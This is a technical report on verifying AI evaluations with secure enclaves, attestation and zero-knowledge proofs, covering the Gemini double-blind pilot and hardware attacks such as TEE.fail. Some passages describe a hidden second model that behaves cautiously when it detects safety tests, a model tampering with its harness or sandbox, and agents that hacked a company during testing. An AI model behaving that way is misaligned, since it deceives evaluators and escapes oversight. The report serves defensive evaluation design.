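The enclave and the GPU produce separate reports, and the GPU's report does not show which enclave is using it. An operator could connect the enclave to a modified or imitation device and forward a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. The connected device could then copy the weights or change the answers while both reports passed every check. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes related relay and "mix-and-match" attacks, which work when nothing ties the pieces of evidence to one physical machine.

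*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) closes the gap by placing the GPU's report in the user-data field of the CPU's report, so that one signature covers both. (Intel TDX, like AMD's SEV-SNP, turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave.) The software in the enclave fills in that field, so it must first check the GPU it is actually connected to. A verifier can tell whether it does so only from the source code of the measured software. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a remote service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, and the model's owner releases the decryption key for the weights only after that check.

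### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. The attestation must identify the model by the hashes of its weights and code (G1) and tie the output to an approved version of the audit (G2). Weights and audit data must stay confidential (G3). The hashes of the image, model and audit must be public, along with build steps that others can verify (G4). The enclave must keep nothing from one session to the next (G5), and users must later be able to check that a reply came from the audited model (G6).

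The paper's threat model includes two kinds of adversary. The network adversary (A1) can intercept, change and forge messages, though the paper excludes attacks that only block the service. The physical and privileged adversary (A2) can copy memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, and exploit side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through timing. Isolation and memory encryption are supposed to stop A2, although researchers have found ways around both on some chips.

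The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into memory, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and designed a separate protocol to prove that the smaller copy came from the original. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarizing news articles), and ToxicChat (testing whether a model produces toxic replies). They repeated the tests outside the enclave on two ordinary CPU machines and, with the 16-bit model, on a GPU.

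| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A token is a fragment of text, averaging about four characters in these English tests. The enclave took about 15 hours for 100,000 tokens, while the GPU took about 8 minutes.

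By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, which matches the CPU without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12). Most of the increase comes from moving from the GPU to a CPU, which multiplies the cost by about 22. Putting the test in an enclave multiplies it by another 2.2, mainly because the researchers had to rent a machine twice the size to leave room for the host system. The enclave reduced the speed on four cores by only 10 percent.

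The accuracy figures show no sign that the enclave itself changes a model's answers. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the three CPU results are within the range that chance would produce. The 4-bit weights, shorter context and answer format probably explain more of the drop from the GPU score than the enclave does. If the researchers exclude replies that their program couldn't parse, the enclave's accuracy rises from 51.4 to 57.4 percent, so about one reply in ten was unreadable. Attestation would still certify the 51.4 percent, because the agreed scoring code produced it.

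### What confidential GPUs cost

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead "as small as 5×". Most measured overheads of the confidential mode itself are much lower. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B on one NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode and lost 4 to 8 percent of throughput (tokens per second). They also found that enclaves on Intel CPUs added less than 10 percent overhead when the model fitted on a single processor. This supports the view that the Cambridge prototype's slowness comes mostly from the CPU rather than the enclave.

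Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the same type of GPU. They report throughput drops of 17.7 percent for Mistral 7B and 21.1 percent for Qwen3 30B, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Relative to the normal speed, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. They also switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, so an evaluator shouldn't copy their configuration.

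Confidential computing now works across several GPUs at once, which the largest models require. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not. NVIDIA has made a protected mode generally available for servers with eight GPUs of its Hopper generation (H100 and H200), and the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) also supports up to eight. Blackwell encrypts the data that travels between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026).

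Published throughput losses from confidential computing on multi-GPU systems range from almost none to about half. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs on one server with eight B200s, changing only the confidential mode.

| Source | Hardware and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
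| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four and eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), adapted software | About 1.5% and 3% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, Qwen3.5 397B, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6, unadapted software | 30–48% |

The low multi-GPU figures come from Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, and from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in enclaves, but so does Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, which published the worst results in the table. The sources agree that the spread is mainly due to software.

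The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down in confidential mode, but communication between the CPU and GPU takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds for each command that the CPU sends to the GPU. In one test with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, each step of text generation needed about 185 commands. That added 185 × 12 μs ≈ 2.2 ms to a step that otherwise took 4.5 ms, making it about 50% longer. To reduce this delay, software can record the whole sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. Another delay arises when the CPU waits for the GPU to return each new token before preparing the next step. Adapted software moves that wait to a separate thread.

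An evaluator can reduce the relative slowdown by sending many questions at once, which spreads the fixed delays over more work. In Verma and Drean's tests with unadapted software, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 118 percent for a single short request and by 49 percent for 32 long requests at once. A test in which one agent works through a long task alone is therefore slowed more. The relative slowdown is also larger for short answers. In single runs by Asad and Grunseid, the loss was about 14 percent with answers of 256 tokens and 1 percent with answers of 2,048. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity, which seems a sensible starting point if the evaluator first tests its own software in confidential mode.

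These figures leave out the time it takes to start the enclave. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 gigabytes per second on the usual fast route from CPU to GPU in confidential mode, down from about 56. Loading a terabyte of weights at that rate takes between one and a half and four minutes. Hashing the same weights at the laptop speed that Karamuk and colleagues measured would take 40 minutes. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and doesn't slow down individual requests. These delays are not a serious obstacle for an evaluation that runs for hours.

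### Available tools

An evaluator who wants to use existing software has few choices. One is ManaTEE, which TikTok started in 2024 and which is now an open-source project under the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe how the software loads a secret model and an agreed script into an enclave, runs tests from lm-evaluation-harness, and signs the results together with a nonce and hashes of the model and script. They give no figures for cost or speed. They also say that the report's "eat_nonce" field holds a hash of the model. A model has the same hash in every run, so this value can't show that a report is new. To check that, a user would need to find out where the fresh nonce is.

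*Laminator* (2024) is more general. It produces signed "property cards" for machine-learning models and can attest to any property that a Python program can compute, such as an accuracy score. *PAL*M* (2026) extends property attestation to large generative models. The research organisation RAND warns in its guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* that AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, was still under development in August 2025 and unsuitable for production. Anyone planning an attested evaluation of a large model should therefore expect to do some engineering, especially to connect the GPU's report, the log and the reproducible image.

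### Checking a published result

A verifier should download the signed statement, the CPU and GPU reports, the log entries for the run, and the source code and build instructions for the image, along with any public weights, questions and answers. The verifier must get the root certificates and revocation lists from the chip manufacturers, because a dishonest developer could post a false root certificate next to a false report.

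| Recompute or look up | Compare with | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the CPU and GPU reports | Manufacturers' root certificates and revocation lists | A bad signature makes the report worthless. A revoked certificate means that the manufacturer no longer vouches for the chip or its firmware, and the test needs repeating on sound hardware. |
| Debug setting in the CPU report | "Off" | The operator may have been able to read or change the enclave's memory. |
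| Measurement of an image built from the public source | Measurement in the report | Different software ran, or the build is not reproducible. Until somebody explains the difference, nobody outside knows what ran. |
| Hash of the log entry for the start of the run, with the beacon value | Nonce in the report | The report belongs to another run, or nobody registered this run in advance. |
| Hash of the GPU report | User-data field of the CPU report | A device outside the enclave may have handled the weights and answers. |
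| Model hash in the signed statement | Developer's commitment and, for open models, a hash of the downloadable weights | The developer tested another model or a converted copy. A converted copy needs its own signed record of the conversion. |
| Hashes of the questions and scoring code in the statement | Evaluator's commitments | The enclave ran another version of the test. |
| Hash of the published result | Result hash in the statement | Somebody changed the result after the run. If the statement contains no such hash, nothing ties the number to the run. |
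| Score from marking the saved answers again | Published score | The answers are incomplete, or the scoring varies from run to run, as it can with an AI judge. |
| All runs that the log lists for this model and test | Runs that the developer or evaluator reported | Somebody left out a run. A start without a result counts as the rules registered beforehand say. |

A mismatch in the measurement is the hardest to interpret, because it can come from an honest team's careless build or a dishonest team's doctored image. The verifier can ask for the exact image file, measure it, and compare it with their own build. If only timestamps differ, a careless build is the likely explanation. A verifier who lacks the skill to rebuild the image can use someone else's rebuild, as long as that person is independent of both the developer and the evaluator.

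## What an enclave evaluation still asks people to trust

A verifier could carry out almost none of these checks on the best-known enclave evaluation so far. On August 27, 2026, Google announced that outside organisations had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions Google could not see, in hardware that hid the model's weights from the testers. The arrangement did much to protect both the questions and the weights, but it left Google with several jobs that a sceptical evaluator would want somebody else to do.

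### The Gemini pilot and its rehearsal

Google DeepMind was the developer in the pilot. The evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, supplied the questions. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that collects code and data from both sides and controls what the enclave runs. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation of the same model, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

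AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The pilot used part of a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues' technical report on the pilot gives the benchmark version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. A published hash of the question file would have settled which questions AVERI used.

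The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 in a virtual machine on Google Cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the machine's memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them, but nobody published a score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative and some small-scale quantitative findings, and took no payment.

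Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, a figure they took from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. They did not measure the overhead in their own pilot. Chrapek and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, tested the same type of GPU and found losses between 4 and 17.5 percent. At any of these figures, computing was a smaller burden than the legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck.

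OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used no secret material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

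The rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, so the host was neither the developer nor the evaluator, but it involved no real secrets. The Gemini pilot protected real secrets but ran on the developer's own cloud.

### Approving code that nobody may read

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only privilege is that it can switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation. Each can then upload a mock version of its model or benchmark so the other can write code that fits it. After that, they upload the real files and programs, and each reviews the other's code. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved it, and the parties can choose in advance who will receive the result.

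Approval is simple if each side can read all the code. Trask and colleagues use the old example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes two numbers and outputs which is larger, check that the enclave has loaded it, and send in their balances. Approving the code for a model evaluation is harder because the developer's inference code and the evaluator's grading code may contain trade secrets.

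Their solution is to let each side black out the secret parts of its code and restrict what those parts can do. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list. The list includes adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. If no approved function can send data out of the enclave, a program that calls only approved functions can't either.

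The argument also requires that the developer cannot read the model's replies, because they leave the enclave and hidden inference code could disguise the prompts as part of them. In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the replies, so Google could not have recovered the prompts this way. An evaluator who plans to share outputs with the developer should share only a few aggregate numbers.

Even a small leak would be enough to expose the questions. Take 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, and allow 18 bits per token:

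1,000 × 50 × 18 = 900,000 bits ≈ 110 kilobytes.

A model that fills a quarter of an 80-gigabyte GPU has 20 gigabytes of weights, about 180,000 times the size of the question set. A hidden channel that would take years to leak the weights could therefore leak the whole question set in minutes, so the evaluator has more reason than the developer to insist on a strict list.

A strict list of allowed functions does nothing to prevent deceptive answers. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any neural network, so the hidden code could use only allowed functions and still contain a second, more cautious model that takes over whenever a prompt looks like a safety test. AVERI would then receive polite refusals and could not tell that they came from the second model. Ruling this out requires a trusted person to read the hidden code, or evidence that the tested system behaves like the one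 the public uses.

The pilot did not apply the list to all the code. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only layers from open-source libraries was too much work for the project, and Trask and colleagues concede that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted." They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. For the remaining code, AVERI had to rely on Google's word and on whatever limits the surrounding system placed on outgoing traffic.

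### The developer as host and verifier

The case for trusting an enclave usually depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. That assumption is sensible for a hospital that rents a server to analyse patient records, because the cloud provider has no particular interest in the records and both companies would risk their business by stealing them.

The Gemini pilot was different because the evaluator needed protection from the company that ran the machine.

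| Job | 2024 rehearsal | Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then the Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Host of the machine | Microsoft | Google |
| Checking the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| CPU and GPU | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Approval software | OpenMined | OpenMined |

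Google also supplied the enclave's operating system, which is part of its Confidential Space product. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can reproduce it.

Google's services then signed and verified the attestation report. This undermines the assumption about collusion, because Google could in principle have issued a false statement about its own machine without Intel's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. Their general description of the method sets a higher standard, in which anyone can rebuild every layer above the firmware and each participant verifies the report without a central service.

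Intel's attestation service was also available as a verifier, at least for the CPU. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space and tested attestation of Intel TDX machines with both Intel's service and Google's. NCC Group's *Public Report*, which summarizes the review, says that Google commissioned it in the spring of 2025 and describes Intel's service as independent. Anyone who uses an Intel enclave already has to trust Intel, so switching to its service would have meant relying on Google for one less thing without having to trust another company. The operating system would still have come from Google.

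The approval software, PySyft, also has ties to Google. Andrew Trask, the technical report's first author, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and half of the report's 30 authors list Google. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. PySyft is open source, so an evaluator worried about these ties can have someone else read the code.

How much this matters depends on what Google stood to gain from cheating. The model was small and a year old, the report on it was confidential, and four other organisations were watching the project. Google would have risked a lot by cheating and gained almost nothing, so AVERI was right to accept the arrangement for a first trial. It would be a poor one for a test that decides whether Google may release a new model.

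### Secret questions and true results

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a method in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." In medicine, a double-blind trial prevents the expectations of patients and doctors from biasing the result. In the Gemini pilot, the term refers to keeping the weights and prompts secret, which does not establish whether the result is true.

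Secrecy did give AVERI some protection against a false result. Google could not have trained the model on prompts that no model had processed. AVERI did the grading, so Google couldn't invent or alter the score. If the enclave worked as intended, nobody at Google could read a prompt during the run and rewrite the reply by hand. But AVERI could not establish that the weights and hidden code were the ones used in the public product, and Google published no commitment to either before the test.

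Outsiders have much less evidence. The technical report contains no score, no hash of the weights, no measurements and no attestation report. Anyone who doubts that the evaluation took place as described can only ask the participants. AVERI deserves some trust because it took no money for the work and has a reputation to lose, but people trusted evaluators for the same reasons long before enclaves existed.

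Google and AVERI could have published more without exposing anything. Salted hashes of the weights and the questions reveal neither. The raw reports from the CPU and GPU, the hashes of the programs and a hash of the graded replies would have let outsiders check at least that a particular set of files had gone into an enclave and a particular set of replies had come out. AVERI could also have published a few randomly chosen prompts so that other people could judge its grading. Those prompts could not have been used again, but thousands more were in reserve.

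### If the model tampers with its own test

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day help test very capable models. If such a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, they write, the hash would no longer match the attestation and "the instance would immediately come to a halt."

Ordinary attestation doesn't detect changes made after a program loads, because the platform takes its measurements only at loading. If the program later changes in memory, the stored hash stays the same, a new report still matches, and the machine keeps running. The technical report gives the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and alter the code after the enclave had signed its hash. A model that gained the same access could also alter the code.

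A security audit of WhatsApp found ways to change software without affecting the attestation. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, uses enclaves with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs to summarise users' messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the firm found before launch, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the measurement, so a dishonest employee could have used those settings to run malicious code. In another, the host could give false information about the machine's hardware and so gain access to protected memory. The attestation would have remained valid in both cases. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

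Some platforms, including Intel TDX, let software add measurements while it runs. This helps only if the software has not been compromised by the time it takes them, and the verifier has to keep requesting new reports. Trask and colleagues' suggestion does hold for tampering with the system's stored image. If a model altered that image, the next launch would produce a different measurement, and a verifier who checked it would refuse to continue.

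In a test such as AILuminate, the model has little opportunity to tamper because it only writes replies. It has much more in tests of hacking ability, where it is given tools and told to break into systems. MINT Research also covers the inquiries into one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. An evaluator who runs such a test in an enclave should put the model's tools in a separate virtual machine from the harness and the scorer, and make the harness's files read-only. The evaluator should also send an encrypted log out of the enclave throughout the run, so that a model that takes control halfway through can't erase the record of how it did so.

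### Keys, firmware and physical access

Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and certificates. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that users therefore have to trust the hardware's designer and manufacturer. If a chip's secret keys leak, anyone who has them can sign a convincing attestation report for a machine that has no protection.

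Users also have to trust the firmware, the lowest layers of software, which control the processor and its security functions. Intel and AMD keep this firmware closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because every customer gets the same firmware, so a dishonest operator cannot target one victim. That is true only as long as the chip rejects firmware from anyone but its manufacturer. In February 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the chip. The weakness let an operator with administrator rights load malicious microcode on a machine of its choice. AMD responded with updates, and a remote verifier can confirm that a machine has them.

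Three other breaks matter for anyone who relies on an enclave evaluation:

- TEE.fail, from October 2025, used physical access to a machine to extract secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which according to SecurityWeek also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.
- Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, gave a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD enclaves and the ability to forge attestation reports, using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware.
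- Staleus, from June 2026, let a host with control of the software that manages its virtual machines read and change an AMD enclave that had passed attestation, as its discoverers explain in *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*.

The AMD flaws do not affect the Gemini pilot, which used an Intel processor, though the 2024 rehearsal ran on AMD. However, Unmitigated Risk lists two 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX.

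Manufacturers can usually fix a firmware flaw by releasing a new version. A verifier then has to set a minimum version and reject reports from anything older. *Attestable Audits* similarly notes that measuring the enclave's base image lets users stop trusting it after someone finds a vulnerability. Checking the version is easy to get wrong. WhatsApp's software enforced a minimum, but it relied on the version number that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware can falsify. Meta now takes the number from AMD's signed certificate.

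A newly published attack also casts doubt on older results. Suppose an enclave signed a score in January, and in April researchers publish a way to forge reports from the same firmware. The signature still passes every check, but an attacker could have produced it in May and dated it January. A January entry in a transparency log rules out this backdating, but someone who already knew of the flaw could have forged the report in January. Whoever relies on the score should record the firmware version next to it and repeat the test if an important decision still depends on the score.

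No firmware update fixes TEE.fail, an attack that bears directly on the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. By then TEE.fail had shown that somebody with physical access could extract the keys, using equipment that Unmitigated Risk says costs about $1,000. An operator who has the machine may therefore not need the manufacturer's cooperation. Chip makers do not promise to prevent such attacks. Ordinary cloud customers can accept that because the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the machines, but in the pilot the guards worked for the developer. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the hardware, but a sceptic could not have ruled it out from the enclave alone.

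### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is for the evaluator to check the hardware's report directly instead of accepting a statement from the developer's service. The evaluator would need a program to check signatures, a list of acceptable firmware versions and somebody who can maintain both. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anybody can run an attestation service, though its users then have to trust whoever runs it. A reproducible operating system would take more engineering, because the signing keys would have to stay out of the part the processor measures.

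A neutral host removes the developer's physical control over the machine. The think tank Pour Demain has designed an audit system of this kind, and Tinfoil (2026), which sells the enclave hosting the design uses, describes a trial of it. The system lets auditors record and alter a model's internal activity as well as read its replies. The trial measured an overhead of 33 to 38 percent for such work, which is acceptable for a single evaluation.

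The developer's worry about its weights is harder to settle. Once the weights are on somebody else's machine, they are exposed to physical attacks, and the developer may have spent far more on the model than the evaluator spent on the questions. Neutral hosts are also scarce among the largest cloud companies, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A smaller hosting company or a public computing centre may be more neutral, but it probably has fewer security guards.

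The evaluator could also run the same test on several platforms, such as Intel and AMD processors at different hosts, and accept the result only if they all agree. Suppose there is an independent 5 percent chance that an attacker controls each platform. With *k* platforms, a false result passes only if the attacker controls all of them, which has a probability of 0.05<sup>k</sup>. But every platform has to hold the questions and weights, so an attacker who controls any one of them can leak both. The probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>, which rises as platforms are added.

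| Platforms | Chance that a false result passes | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Running the evaluation on several vendors' hardware therefore makes the result more trustworthy but puts the secrets at greater risk. The benefit is also smaller than it looks in the table because the platforms share weaknesses. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, and a test of a large model will probably use NVIDIA GPUs whichever company made the CPU. If there is a 1 percent chance that one attack defeats every platform, adding platforms can't reduce the chance of a false result below 1 percent.

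The evaluator can limit the leak by repeating only part of the test. Suppose it asks all 500 questions on one platform and repeats a random 50 on another. If an attacker on the first platform changed 20 answers, there is about an 88 percent chance that the repeated questions include at least one of them. The second host sees only a tenth of the questions, though it still needs the full weights. The evaluator also has to allow for differences not caused by tampering, since different chips can round numbers differently and so produce different text.

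Splitting a secret between several parties can in principle protect it even if one of them is dishonest. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines cryptography, which ensures that Google learns only totals for a whole population of users, with enclaves as a second layer of protection. Adding up numbers this way takes little computation, but running a large language model on data that stays split or encrypted takes far more, so evaluators can't simply copy the design.

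Physical inspection is the most direct way to deal with TEE.fail. An inspector would open the machine before the test, look for added devices, note the processor's identity, seal the case and check the seal afterwards. The verifier would compare that identity with the one in the attestation so the operator couldn't answer from another machine. Meta does something similar for WhatsApp by restricting which processors users' devices accept and publishing the identities of authorised machines in an external log, but Meta controls those machines itself.

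Inspection cannot rule out that someone extracted the processor's keys beforehand. A stricter evaluator could buy the processor, or pick it at random from a new shipment, and keep it under guard until the test. For the single GPU in the Gemini pilot, this would have taken a few days of work and access to a Google data centre. Larger models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of them as their next step. The inspector would then have to examine every machine, and could still miss information leaking through the timing of messages between GPUs, a risk that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues raised after the 2024 rehearsal.

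## Proofs and repeat runs in place of trusted hardware

If an evaluator doesn't want to rely on a chip maker's keys or on whoever guards the machine, the developer can attach a mathematical proof to its answers, or a second party that holds the weights can rerun the test. Proofs were far too slow for large models until recently, and repeat runs rarely reproduce the same text exactly.

### How a proof of a score works

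*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiable testing" to mean a proof that a reported metric comes from the declared test data and the committed model. The developer first commits to the weights and must then turn the model's computation into statements that a verifier can check without seeing the weights.

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain that any computation can be rewritten as a series of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the public inputs are 4 and 5 and the secret weights are 3 and −2, the developer records

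a = 3 × 4 = 12, b = −2 × 5 = −10, c = a + b = 2, y = 2.

Each value must satisfy a constraint, such as c = a + b. Replacing negative numbers with zero is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the developer shows that the input and output, (c, y), appear as a pair in a fixed table of allowed pairs. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion of these table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters.

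A verifier who spot-checked a few of those values would almost certainly miss a single false one. The developer therefore encodes the whole list as a polynomial and commits to it. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so one false value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, and a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it. If the degree is 2<sup>30</sup> and there are 2<sup>124</sup> possible points, a false polynomial passes with probability at most 2<sup>30</sup>/2<sup>124</sup> = 2<sup>−94</sup>. A zero-knowledge system also mixes in random numbers so that the opened values reveal nothing about the weights.

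South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe what they call the first practical system for proving the scores of arbitrary models. Their software compiles a model from a standard file format into a circuit. The developer runs the test as usual, then proves for each question that weights matching the published hash produce the answer the model gave.

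The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them all with the answers. Anyone can then calculate the accuracy, or look for something the developer did not report, such as whether the errors fall mainly on one group of people. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers. To avoid this, the developer can make one further proof that checks all the others, compares each answer with the key and outputs only the accuracy. A verifier then learns the hash of the weights, the test, the score and the general architecture of the model, but not the weights or the answers. This proof has to include the scoring, which is easy for multiple-choice questions. On a programming test, it would have to cover running every program the model wrote.

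Unlike an enclave, a proof cannot hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model. The questions must therefore be new, or be drawn after the developer has committed to its weights.

South and colleagues tested eight kinds of model, including these:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Key needed for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
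| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

For a language model, one output is one token. At 2,781 seconds per output, a test of 500 questions with one-letter answers would take about 16 days on one machine. That time is for a model with a quarter of a million parameters, while the models that companies advertise have hundreds of billions.

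The system also needs public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. To reduce this risk, many contributors add randomness in turn, and the parameters are safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Newer systems based only on hashes avoid the problem.

### The largest models proved so far

By November 2026, the largest model whose output had been proved was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them per token. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare produced the proof with a prototype called FlashProve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's system, Sable, handles smaller models but longer texts. Comparing these systems with an earlier one,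 zkLLM, gives an idea of the progress since 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides the figures for zkLLM.

| | FlashProve | Sable | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-2-7B |
| Proving time | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | 388 s for one inference |
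| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 183 kB |
| Time to check | 17 s on 24 CPU threads | 19 s on one CPU core | 2.4 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

At these speeds, proving a whole benchmark is practical. If 500 questions each filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove the answers in about 80 minutes. The proofs would take up 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them would take about two and a half hours. With Sable and 4,096 tokens per question, proving would take about 13 hours and cost around $32 at the price Solberg gives. The overhead compared with running the model is still large, at 41 to 50 times for Sable and 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, but each test incurs it only once.

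Some widely repeated estimates are much more pessimistic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation that a 2,000-token reply would take 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. The calculation multiplies the time for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model by 2,000. But a developer commits to the weights only once, and a prover that already has the finished reply can cover all its tokens together, as Sable does.

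Text length still limits what can be proved. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question, which is many times more than FlashProve's window. Sable has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens, each in under seven minutes.

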